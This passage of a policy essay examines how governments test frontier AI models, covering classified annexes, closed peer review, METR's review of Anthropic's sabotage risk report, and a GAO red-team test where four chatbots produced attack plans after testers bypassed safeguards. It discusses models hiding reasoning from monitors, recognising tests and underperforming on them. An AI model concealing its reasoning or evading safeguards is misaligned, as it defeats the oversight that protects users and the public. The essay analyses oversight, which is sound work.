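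Pay makes this worse. Like other FFRDCs, the laboratories are exempt from the civil service pay scale, but the department controls how much of their staff's pay it will reimburse. In October 2025 the GAO suggested that paying contract workers' commuting costs could help the NNSA recruit and keep them (Rorie, 2025, *NNSA could improve workforce retention through commuter reimbursement, GAO says*). That might well help at Los Alamos, which is on a remote mesa with expensive housing, but it won't attract many people from OpenAI.

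### Testing a supplier

The laboratories also use the models they test. Claude was available across Livermore, which employs nearly 10,000 people, before the government's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Anthropic said the laboratory's scientists would use it for research on nuclear deterrence, among other things. Anthropic lists the nuclear classifier and the Livermore deal as achievements of the same partnership. OpenAI also works with the laboratories, according to FedScoop.

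The Genesis Mission has tied the national laboratories much more closely to the AI industry. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. In its first year the program obtained $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about 250 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the two laboratories are to lead 13 of the projects. The NNSA has used AI to help develop an experimental flight test vehicle, and wants AI to speed up work on nuclear weapons. A 2025 law requires the department to build AI models from the laboratories' data with private partners, according to eCALS' *DOE releases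 request for information on transformational AI models*.

Amazon complicates this further. It built the NNSA's secret cloud and is also one of Anthropic's largest investors.

None of this has to compromise the nuclear tests. The NNSA exists partly to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, and if it found that Claude helped them, it could ask for stronger safeguards and keep using Claude itself. I worry more about tests of whether a model deceives its users or ignores instructions. A bad result would reflect badly on the laboratories' own research program, and the contractor might lose part of its fee if the department had made progress on Genesis one of the year's goals. Laboratories do get attached to their big projects, as Livermore did to the X-ray laser in the 1980s.

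A laboratory that both tests a company's models and buys them for its own work can lose access for both purposes at once. On 27 February 2026, during the dispute over military use, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and allowed six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department had begun reviewing "all existing contracts and uses", which could include safety tests as well as office subscriptions. Days later, federally funded laboratories still did not know whether they could keep using Claude, according to *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026). A model doesn't become less dangerous when the government stops buying it, so the department would do better to sign testing agreements separately from purchases and to let people with no part in Genesis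 run the tests.

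## How does a classified annex work, and what does it leave out?

A report on tests of a powerful model will often include some information that must stay secret. A classified annex lets the writers put that information in a separate document and publish the rest. CAISI, the NSA or a national laboratory could attach an annex to a report, but an annex doesn't provide the testers, computers or budget needed to run the tests. If Congress requires an annex without giving a capable body the job of testing, the annex will probably contain little.

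### How officials make one

Suppose a government tester has written an 80-page report that contains six secret paragraphs. The tester first marks every paragraph, title, table and bullet point as Top Secret (TS), Secret (S), Confidential (C) or unclassified (U). Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Identification and Markings*, the whole document takes the level of its most sensitive part, so one Secret paragraph makes all 80 pages Secret. Unclassified paragraphs need marks too. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, warns that someone may move an unmarked passage into another briefing, where readers can't tell how to treat it.

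The author then splits the text. The White House's *Classified National Security Information* (Executive Order 13526, 2009) tells officials to use a "classified addendum" whenever practicable if the secrets are a small part of an otherwise unclassified document. The six paragraphs go into the annex, and nearly all of the 80 pages become unclassified. If the secrets appear throughout the report, removing them would leave the text full of gaps, so the author has to write a separate summary.

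A good summary replaces a secret with a vaguer statement that is still true. "The model broke into this missile-warning system" might become "the model found serious flaws in military software". The author also has to check what the unclassified statements reveal together, because the order lets officials classify a collection of harmless facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not. The summary may still need another review before release, since unclassified text can contain a company's secrets.

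Cleared readers see the annex on an approved network or in a secure room, and an AI company's safety team may have neither. Each paragraph is marked with its own classification, so these readers can challenge the secrecy of one paragraph without arguing about the whole report.

### Annexes in Congress

Congress also writes classified annexes. The annual intelligence authorization act authorizes most spending amounts in a classified schedule instead of its public text. Because the act refers to the schedule, the secret amounts have the force of law. Another statute generally bars intelligence agencies from spending money on activities that Congress has not specifically authorized.

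The intelligence committees also write a classified annex that explains the figures and gives the agencies instructions. These instructions are law only if the act makes them law, but agencies usually follow them because they will need the committees' support next year. In some years in the early 2000s, Congress made the reporting duties in the annex legally binding. It could order the NSA to report on a particular AI model in the same way, and the public might never learn of the order.

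A House member who does not sit on the intelligence committee can usually ask to read the annex. The member needs no clearance but must have taken an oath of secrecy, read the annex in the committee's secure rooms, and leave any notes there. Few members have a personal aide cleared to accompany them. The member cannot discuss the contents in open debate or ask an uncleared expert whether they make sense. In 2006 the Boston Globe found that nearly all House members had voted on that year's intelligence bill without reading its secret parts. An annex about AI would be even harder to use, because few members could judge on their own whether a hacking test was well designed.

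Congress also asks agencies for reports, and the usual wording requires an unclassified report that "may include a classified annex". This stops an agency from making the entire report secret, but the agency still decides how much to put in the annex. The unclassified report may not be published either, because it goes to certain committees, which can keep it to themselves unless the law also requires someone to post it.

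The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, a House bill from 2025, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting AI technology from theft. The center could put detailed methods and intelligence assessments in a classified annex, but would have to include general guidelines in an unclassified part suitable for private companies. This is good drafting because it specifies what the unclassified part must contain. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill for classified testing doesn't require an unclassified part.

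### Two presidential memoranda on AI

In October 2024 the White House issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, with a classified annex on "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The public text was nearly 40 pages long, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. The memorandum publicly named the bodies responsible for testing: CAISI's predecessor for voluntary testing, the NSA for classified cyber testing, and the Energy Department for testing nuclear risks. SpaceDaily reported that the annex dealt primarily with threats from adversaries, and quoted a letter complaining that the public knew little about how the NSA, the CIA and other agencies were using AI themselves.

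President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". It does not mention the old annex, which presumably lapsed with the memorandum.

A classified annex stays secret even after it lapses. Officials normally set classification to expire within 10 years but can make it last 25, so the 2024 annex may stay closed until 2034 or even 2049. The public text mentions the annex, so members of the public know what to ask for if they want an earlier review. If they are refused, they can appeal to a panel of senior officials, as ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* explains.

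The new memorandum's own classified annex was due within 90 days, by 3 September. The memorandum names an official for nearly every other task, but not for writing the annex, and describes the annex's subject only as "sensitive national security issues". The White House does not appear to have announced whether it met the deadline. The memorandum also gave the directors of the NSA and national intelligence until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, "at appropriate classification levels". The White House would review these before publication, "where appropriate", so a public edition is possible but not certain.

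Without the annex, it is hard to judge how much the policy has changed. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, stresses that the Biden administration sent frontier models to civilian testers at NIST, while the new approach brings testing inside the national security agencies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official writing in the same piece, sees more continuity than change. Both appear to have written before the new annex was due. If the annex changes who tests models or who gets the results, the public may not find out.

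### How the GAO handled its chatbot test

An agency can also leave dangerous details out of a report without classifying them. In spring 2026, the GAO secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help plan an attack. Each did so in less than 12 hours. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November, identifies them in its results table only as Platforms A to D. Two produced plans for a car bomb, one for a drone attack on the electrical grid, and one for an attack on the grid with firearms. Each platform's safeguards responded, for instance by refusing requests or suspending the account, but the GAO got past them with "common safeguard-bypassing techniques".

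The GAO withheld the prompts, the recipes for the attacks and which models received each scenario, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Experts who reviewed the results for the GAO confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the attacks on the grid would have an effect.

Withholding the names did little harm, because all four models failed. If only two had failed, customers with only letters to go by would have suspected the other two as well and been unable to choose between the models. Even with names, the results could not have supported a ranking, because each model faced only one scenario. Anthropic still objected to the comparison between the models.

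Withholding the prompts matters more. The GAO discussed over 300 of them with one company, which counted about a third of the responses as harmless answers and a third as refusals. Other responses steered the user towards something safer. The testers clearly had to persist, but readers cannot tell how much skill it took or how easily an ordinary criminal could do the same. All four companies told the GAO that their products had improved since the test. Outsiders can't repeat the test to check this, although Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the study, could ask the GAO to repeat it.

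For some sensitive subjects, the GAO writes a restricted edition for officials and a shorter one for the public. There is no public sign that it did so here. If it didn't, a cleared expert who wants the missing details would have to request the GAO's working files, because there would be no annex. The Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the GAO, which is an agency of Congress.

### When the restricted edition replaces the public one

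The Pentagon has an independent office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that checks whether new weapons work. For 2021 it produced a public annual report and a fuller edition marked as controlled unclassified information. In 2026 the office took all its public reports off its website. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Defense News, even though the law requires the office to post its annual reports to Congress online.

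A defense official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of the American military's weaknesses. This argument resembles the rule about collections of harmless facts, and it has some merit because AI makes it much easier to search decades of reports for scattered remarks about one radar. But it would also apply to most public information about weapons, and it is weak for old reports because any foreign government that wanted copies has had years to download them.

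Reclassifying the old reports would have been difficult. Under Executive Order 13526, the head of the agency must personally approve, in writing, the reclassification of each document, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing attention to it. The Pentagon apparently avoided these conditions by restricting access to the reports without classifying them.

Critics suspect that officials wanted less scrutiny. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered cuts to the office, which lost about 74% of its staff and nearly 80% of its budget. The department then proposed a $1.5 trillion budget for 2027. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, called the sequence "suspicious". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation by 26 August.

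Members of Congress can presumably still get the reports, but they have lost the help of the journalists and outside engineers who used to read them. The same could happen to reports on AI models. Once a restricted edition exists, officials can argue that everyone who needs the information already has it. A legal duty to publish makes this harder, but the Pentagon office had such a duty and took its reports down anyway.

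### Dividing a report on an invented model

Imagine that a government institute tests Heron, an invented AI model, on 60 hacking tasks with its safeguards switched off. Twelve of the tasks copy the methods of a foreign hacking group, which the institute knows about only from intelligence. The institute could divide its findings like this:

| Part | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public finding | Heron solved 27 of 60 tasks. The previous version solved 15 with the same tools. Heron "could meaningfully help a skilled attacker". | Anyone |
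| Restricted method | The 48 ordinary tasks, the prompts and tools, and two safeguards that failed in a separate test | The developer and named officials |
| Classified comparison | Heron solved 9 of the 12 tasks based on the foreign group's methods, in about four hours each. The group needs about three weeks. | Cleared readers with a need to know |

A reader of the public part can do some useful arithmetic. Heron's success rate was 45%, and if the tasks are a fair sample of hacking problems, the usual margin of error is

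1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. Heron beat its predecessor by 20 points, and treating the two scores as independent gives that difference a margin of about 17. Heron is therefore probably better at these tasks, but the improvement could be small or very large. The reader can work this out only because the institute published the number of tasks as well as the scores.

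The public part gives much less idea of how dangerous Heron is. If the foreign group needed three hours for each task instead of three weeks, Heron would offer it little, yet both public scores would be the same. Only the word "meaningfully" might change, and the reader has to trust the institute's choice.

The reader also can't tell whether Heron would have scored higher with better tools, because that depends on the restricted method. A member of Congress who has read only the classified comparison hasn't seen the method either. The developer has the method but not the comparison. Nobody outside the institute can check the whole argument unless the institute arranges for someone to read all three parts.

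The institute also has to be careful about what it publishes later. If it releases Heron's score on the ordinary tasks, 18 out of 48, at the developer's request, anyone can subtract that from the overall score of 27 out of 60 and learn that Heron solved 9 of the 12 tasks that the institute wanted to hide. The institute could avoid this by publishing only the score on the ordinary tasks from the start, but that would make Heron look safer than it is, because 18 out of 48 is 37.5%, half its success rate on the methods that real attackers use.

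## How can restricted results be checked by other experts?

In open science, peer review would test whether the conclusions of a report like the one on Heron follow from its evidence. Before publication, a few experts look for mistakes and judge whether the method could support the result. Afterwards, other teams repeat the work or study the same question in a different way.

Secrecy interferes least with finding mistakes, because one cleared reviewer with the right training can redo a calculation. It interferes more with criticism of methods, since people who have spent years in the same secret programme tend to share its assumptions. It interferes most with producing rival results, because a second team needs the same secrets, similar equipment and its own budget.

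Closed review also limits a paper's readers to people chosen for it. The person who finds the flaw in a published paper is often someone the editor would never have thought to ask.

### Rival weapons designers

American nuclear weapons designers have done more closed reviewing than almost anyone. Since the United States stopped exploding test weapons in 1992, they have had to settle disagreements using simulations, old test data and criticism of one another's work. Each of the three weapons laboratories takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). About half of these involve only the laboratory's own staff.

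Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, are rivals. They use different simulation programs and even different equations for how plutonium behaves. When their answers are similar, both laboratories have more reason to trust the result. When the answers differ, the two teams look for the cause and usually end up with a better model.

The most thorough review of this kind took place in 1996 and 1997, when two teams separately re-examined the design and test history of the W76 warhead. The laboratories then moved to smaller reviews that they found less cumbersome. Under a scheme that began in 2008, a laboratory director can ask a team at the other laboratory to model a weapon with its own programs. The team reports only to the director who asked, and no funding depends on its findings. Some current and former directors think the scheme works because nobody wins or loses.

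In the contest to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting in front of Pentagon and NNSA officials. The criticism improved both designs, but in 2015 people at the laboratories still resented how the contest had been run.

Outsiders have caught things that insiders missed. At Sandia, a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found a mathematical error in a safety signal that in-house reviewers had overlooked, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but not about weapons suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. The laboratories chose these examples, so the examples are probably among the best. Still, they suggest that an AI evaluator should sometimes give clearance to a good biologist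 or hacker who has never tested a model.

Sandia has no American rival with the same range of expertise, and its reviews of parts and subsystems only occasionally included outside experts. Similarly, no other agency could easily build a rival to the NSA's cyber benchmark.

The National Academies judged the laboratories' reviews "healthy and robust". But Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance for most of these reviews, including on who should take part and what to do with the findings. Some observers also worried that the two laboratories were becoming too alike, because staff move between them and officials encourage them to share programs.

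A little arithmetic shows why that would matter. Suppose each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose they share a method that hides the flaw from both of them 10% of the time, and each team still misses it 20% of the time overall. Each then misses it in one-ninth of the remaining cases, and the chance that both miss it is

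0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.11

The second team is now much less useful, although neither team has become any worse at its job.

### The yearly assessment of the stockpile

Congress has made part of this system compulsory. Every year, the head of each weapons laboratory and the commander of the military's Strategic Command must assess the nuclear weapons they are responsible for. The requirement is in section 6117 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Similar provisions were in section 2525 of Title 50 until Congress repealed it in 2025.

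Each laboratory head must appoint a red team that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The team reviews the assessment and must "subject such matters to challenge". The NNSA may also set up a team from the rival design laboratory that can run its own calculations and experiments and has access to all the test data. The U.S. Code separately requires the government's stockpile plan to include ways of giving every laboratory full access to weapons data for peer review.

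The laboratory heads and the commander report by 1 December. They must state whether the country needs to resume explosive tests, and disclose anything that made this harder to judge. By 1 February the secretaries of defense and energy must send each report to the president "without change". The secretaries can disagree, but only in separate comments. The president must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If the president doesn't, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defense committees themselves by 30 March. All the written submissions are classified.

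Another section of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, bars anyone, including the president's appointees, from acting against a laboratory director for giving the president, the National Security Council or Congress a professional view of the stockpile.

However, the words "without change" protect only the director's report, not the red team's. The red team reports to the director whose work it has challenged, and the director could soften its criticisms when submitting a "concise summary" and discussion of its findings. The team's members from other laboratories reduce this risk, because they would notice and their own directors can also speak to Congress.

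CAISI has no such protection. When officials told it to stop publishing in June 2026, no law required them to send its findings to Congress instead. A rule that CAISI's reports on dangerous models go to the congressional committees unaltered would take little effort and would not require anyone to publish a secret. The schedule of the stockpile assessment would be far too slow to copy, though. In 2007 the GAO found that one yearly assessment took about 14 months and produced seven types of report.

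### Secret journals

Weapons scientists could also present results in secret and hear objections from people at other laboratories. *Secret Science* (Westwick, 2000) describes how the national laboratories accommodated Cold War secrecy within a "classified community" of secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. The interlocking committees presumably had the drawback that the same few people kept judging one another.

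The Pentagon's research agency began sponsoring the secret *Journal of Defense Research* in 1969. In 1985 a Pentagon advisory panel called it "mission essential" and the only classified journal of its type, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The nearest thing to a journal for secret work on AI and hacking is the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, which US intelligence agencies created in 2013. *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away* (Malakoff, 2013) reported that Brad Martin of the NSA, one of the journal's editors, and colleagues had argued that the lack of a peer-reviewed outlet "impedes the quality and progression of sensitive science". They promised an editorial board with experts from inside and outside government.

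Cleared readers can find the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)* on two classified networks. Its public page, on the website of NITRD, a federal research office, invites people to volunteer as reviewers by email. The journal has one deadline a year, 11 July, and a paper that misses it has to wait until the following year, by which time an AI model may have been replaced twice.

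The journal asked authors for titles and abstracts that could be public, so that open indexes could list the papers. But when the NSA released the contents pages of the first three volumes, it had blacked out many of the titles. One of the withheld titles had already appeared in a public GAO report, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

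A competent referee can find a mistake however few people read the paper, so Biddle's sceptical blog post *JSCoRE* is too harsh in calling a secret journal "a kaffeeklatsch, not a scientific forum". But outsiders can't tell how competent the referees are or how many papers they reject. Journal referees also usually judge a written account, and a referee who can't run the model may never discover that a third of the tests crashed.

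### METR reads the unredacted version

A company can show its own secrets to reviewers who have no security clearance. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's deployed models sabotaging people's work in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

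METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process with unusual candor. On 20 August, a small team at METR received a draft of Anthropic's report with the proposed redactions marked. The team also saw the internal reviewers' draft, samples of data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. Anthropic let METR talk to Apollo Research, another testing group, about its findings on an early version of the model. METR could later share the material with the rest of its core staff.

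METR then sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, for instance that the model had not tried to do badly on its tests. It published the list but was not allowed to publish the answers. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them privately. By the time it finished, METR had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

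A reviewer can lead a developer to correct its claims by asking for details, as METR did with Anthropic. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this reasoning for signs of trouble. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it, which makes the monitors less useful. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

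METR agreed with the main conclusion but disputed some of the argument. Anthropic held that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on a bad goal almost by instinct, without needing to reason about it in writing. It also thought the model might recognise tests without saying so, in which case good behaviour during the tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic supposed. An early version of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic then fixed many of them and METR added some new ones, leaving three significant and nine minor issues in the published version.

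The nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic read the review before publication. The two sides informally understood that the company would look only for leaks of confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. An informal understanding is weak protection, and a reviewer working with a less cooperative company would want that limit in the contract.

METR also judged the redactions, which covered matters such as training methods and the filtering of training data, to be reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Anthropic's models differed from one another, including estimates of how much computing had gone into them. METR asked Anthropic to summarise this material, and the final report gives some details, but METR could not verify the computing estimates. A company that wanted to mislead its reviewers could probably have done so here, since it supplied most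 of the evidence and METR had little else to compare it with.

Later reviews left a better record of what changed. When Anthropic revised its report on Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026). METR did the same in May for a section on AI models that automate research (METR, 2026).

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version of the report, marks objections that METR dropped or softened because of information Anthropic shared privately. Readers can't see that information, but they know that it changed the reviewers' minds. The review also discloses that Anthropic had privately admitted to methodological problems in one of its experiments. METR's verdict was "Uncertain" on whether Opus 4.6 was unable to hide bad goals from its testers.

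The same method can cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Any evaluator with secret evidence could include the same statement if it is true.

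### Two institutes, one model

A reviewer who reads a report depends on tests that somebody else ran. Joint testing avoids this dependence. In late 2024, CAISI and the British institute both tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then tested OpenAI's o1.

The American and British institutes ran what they called separate but complementary tests of Claude. To test hacking, the Americans used 40 public challenges, and the British used 47, most of which they had written privately. This was not strict replication. If the Americans had found the model much better at hacking than the British did, the cause might have been the questions, the tools or a mistake. To catch mistakes, both institutes would have to run some of the same tasks without seeing each other's results. Different tests are better for checking whether a conclusion holds generally, for much the same reason that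 Los Alamos and Livermore benefit from using different simulation programs. A sensible joint evaluation would include both shared and separate tests.

The two institutes answer to different governments, which is a considerable advantage because the White House could tell CAISI to stop publishing, but not UK AISI. Both still need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model, so a company that didn't want two sets of results could refuse one of the institutes. The institutes might also settle their disagreements before they publish a joint report. Printing each institute's scores separately would prevent this.

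The institutes' July 2026 report on Kimi K3 is easier to check than most because Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. Once the weights are available, other researchers can run similar tests, though they would need to build their own versions of any tests the institutes kept private.

The December cryptography findings may have had a second opinion of this kind. Ollie Whitehouse called the discovery valid, which is strong evidence if mathematicians at Britain's cyber security centre had first worked through the proof themselves, but adds very little if they were relying on the NSA's account.

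### Two proposals from 2026

Companies choose whether to invite METR or an institute to check their results. Scientific conferences have some power to make them do so, because researchers want their papers accepted. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, use this power.

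Under one proposal, authors who claim that an advanced model is safe enough would have to list each claim and the evidence for it. If the evidence is harmless, they publish it. If it is dangerous but can be shared confidentially, a panel of experts examines it. If even confidential review is impossible, the authors may still mention the result, but they can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

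The panel would have five to seven members, drawn from universities, national AI safety institutes and independent evaluators such as METR, who would serve for three years. Members would have to withdraw from a case if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, or had a funding relationship with the authors' organisation in the past two. Members would examine the evidence on a secure system that logs their access and forbids local copies. The panel would then publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim, with any caveats.

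This is a good design for test questions and company secrets, but the time allowed looks far too short. The proposal budgets 40 to 60 hours per paper across the panel, or about six to 12 hours per member. METR spent more than two months on Anthropic's first report. A panel member with one working day could catch a badly defined threshold, but could hardly read a few thousand prompts and answers. The trial would also take at most five papers a year.

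Other gaps are that the public statement doesn't have to record a minority view and that members sign it by role instead of by name. Most university researchers have no clearance, so classified evidence would generally end up in the category that can't support a strong claim. That is a fair result for a scientific conference, but it doesn't help anyone check the evidence. A company can also avoid the panel by publishing on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies want the prestige of peer review. This may be true of their researchers, but probably few customers or officials would notice whether a safety claim had appeared at NeurIPS.

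Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a code for the whole field, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for disputes over dangerous information. The people who settle those disputes should probably be named, and authors should be able to appeal. Naming them lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, which they can't do with the anonymous NeurIPS panel, but it also lets lobbyists and foreign spies know whom to approach. An appeal gives authors some protection against a committee that hides or demands too much, but it takes time and someone else has to see the secret information.

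To show the need for such a code, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The measure is also rather unfair, because other researchers normally replicate a paper after it comes out, so the paper can't cite them. Navaie coded the papers alone and plans a larger study with a second person.

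### How the models compare

| Form of review | Reviewers | Independence | Access to raw data | Record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival weapons laboratories | Many experts at the other laboratories, sometimes British ones | Separate staff and methods, but the same parent agency | Very good | The director summarises it in a classified report |
| Classified journal | Cleared volunteers; number not public | Hard for outsiders to judge | Depends on what the authors submit | Not public |
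| METR's 2025 review | A small team, later its core staff | Separate organisation, but the company controlled access and could read the text first | Full report and some data; computing estimates unverified | Published in detail |
| Joint testing by CAISI and UK AISI | Two technical staffs | Two governments, but both may need the developer's consent | Each can test the model itself | Only if the institutes print it |
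| Proposed NeurIPS panel | Five to seven people | Strict rules on conflicts of interest | The full test package, for a few hours | Caveats, but no minority opinions |

The weapons laboratories have the best access to data and the largest pool of real experts, but this took decades of public money because the government paid for two complete design teams. METR has by far the best public record of disagreement, and its review cost little by comparison. A government could combine these strengths by paying a second team to rerun the most important secret tests and letting it publish, in general terms, a list of what it disputed.

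The small pool of reviewers will remain a problem for classified AI work. JASON, a group of cleared academics that advises the government, could help, as could the FFRDCs that Liu wants to use as assessors. But both would need current experience with frontier models, which few people outside AI companies have.

### The least a closed review should contain

At least one reviewer should come from an institution that had no part in the tests, and should not depend on the testers' boss for money or promotion. An in-house colleague can catch arithmetic errors, but Sandia's internal reviews show that everyone at an institution can overlook the same mistake.

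The reviewer should see the model's actual answers as well as the report, and regrade or rerun some of them. This need not take long. Suppose the institute had wrongly graded six of Heron's 60 tasks. If a reviewer regrades 15 of the tasks, chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six errors is

1 − C(54, 15) ÷ C(60, 15) ≈ 0.84

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. One error would be reason enough to check the other 45.

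The testers should reply to each objection in writing. The reviewers' report, including any minority view, should then go unaltered to the officials who decide what to do about the model. The stockpile law requires this for laboratory directors' reports but not for their red teams' reports, and a law on AI testing should cover both kinds.

The public should get a short statement that gives the number of reviewers and their institutions, what they saw, what they could not verify, who could change their text, and whether they agreed with the result. METR's 2025 review contains nearly all of this. An agency may have good reason to withhold the names of cleared reviewers, but it would struggle to explain how an adversary could use the fact that two of five reviewers disagreed.

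## What does earlier restricted research show?

Governments and private groups have kept research from outside experts for decades. A few of those projects left enough documents to show who could check the work and how it turned out. They include an American laser weapon, an attempt at psychic spying, two papers on bird flu, and a private institute's work on AI.

### Livermore's X-ray laser

In the early 1980s the Lawrence Livermore laboratory was trying to use a nuclear explosion to power X-ray beams that could destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The work became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. The designs and test results were secret, so officials relied heavily on Livermore's own scientists to judge how promising the weapon was.

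Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory, was very enthusiastic about the laser. In December 1983 he wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that measurements from a nuclear test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, the manager responsible for the laser programme, drafted a correction saying that the agreement was only "qualitative" and that the laser was not ready for engineering. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it, so he didn't.

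A year later, Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the government's chief arms control negotiator, claiming that a single laser of a newer design, "the size of an executive desk", could potentially shoot down the Soviet Union's entire land-based missile force. The design existed mainly in theory, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted a reply calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely", and Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

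Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. He said the laboratory then relegated him to entry-level status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. In April 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, and the press reported it that October. By then he had been trying to resolve the dispute inside the laboratory for more than three years. Energy Secretary John Herrington responded that scientists should fight such things out "inside the lab", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

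Congress's auditors then investigated, and their report, GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), contains much that supports Teller's defenders. Woodruff and other managers had made claims similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff told officials that two of the three disputed measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. Teller had hedged his claims about the newer design with phrases such as "considerable luck". Batzel disliked Woodruff's second letter because it asked an arms negotiator for money, and he suggested that Woodruff make his case in person, which Woodruff did for about two hours.

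The Energy Department also commissioned two reviews, which found that Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own, not the laboratory's. The officials who heard them did not feel misled.

This evidence weakens the charge that Teller deceived the government, but doesn't show that he was right about the laser. The GAO used the laboratory's official statements as its standard and did not check whether anyone's claims were correct. The Energy Department's two reviewers were a former president of Sandia and a former director of Livermore. Livermore's managers sided with Woodruff on two important technical points. His successor told the auditors that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the claim about the desk-sized weapon.

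Few people were in a position to catch mistakes. Los Alamos, as a rival, might have caught them, but its staff had helped prepare a 1984 plan with an optimistic date for the earlier version of the laser. Livermore itself caught one important error, but only after Wood had used the incorrect test results to brief William Casey, the director of the CIA, in April 1985. Woodruff couldn't get a meeting with Casey to explain his objections. GAO (1986), an earlier audit, found no "design flaw" in the measuring instruments, but confirmed that Livermore's scientists had come to doubt some of the data and had rearranged some equipment.

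Representative Pete Stark wanted the GAO to retract its 1988 report as biased, and the agency refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). Woodruff became head of the laboratory's treaty verification programme. The United States never built the weapon, and in 1992 it stopped the nuclear tests the research needed.

Even if Teller acted in good faith, Batzel handled the disagreement badly. Teller's claims reached senior officials in writing, while Woodruff had to make most of his objections in conversation, and to fewer people. An Energy Department reviewer defended Batzel's right to do this but conceded that including more of Woodruff's views would have made the record more complete.

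### Twenty years of psychic spying

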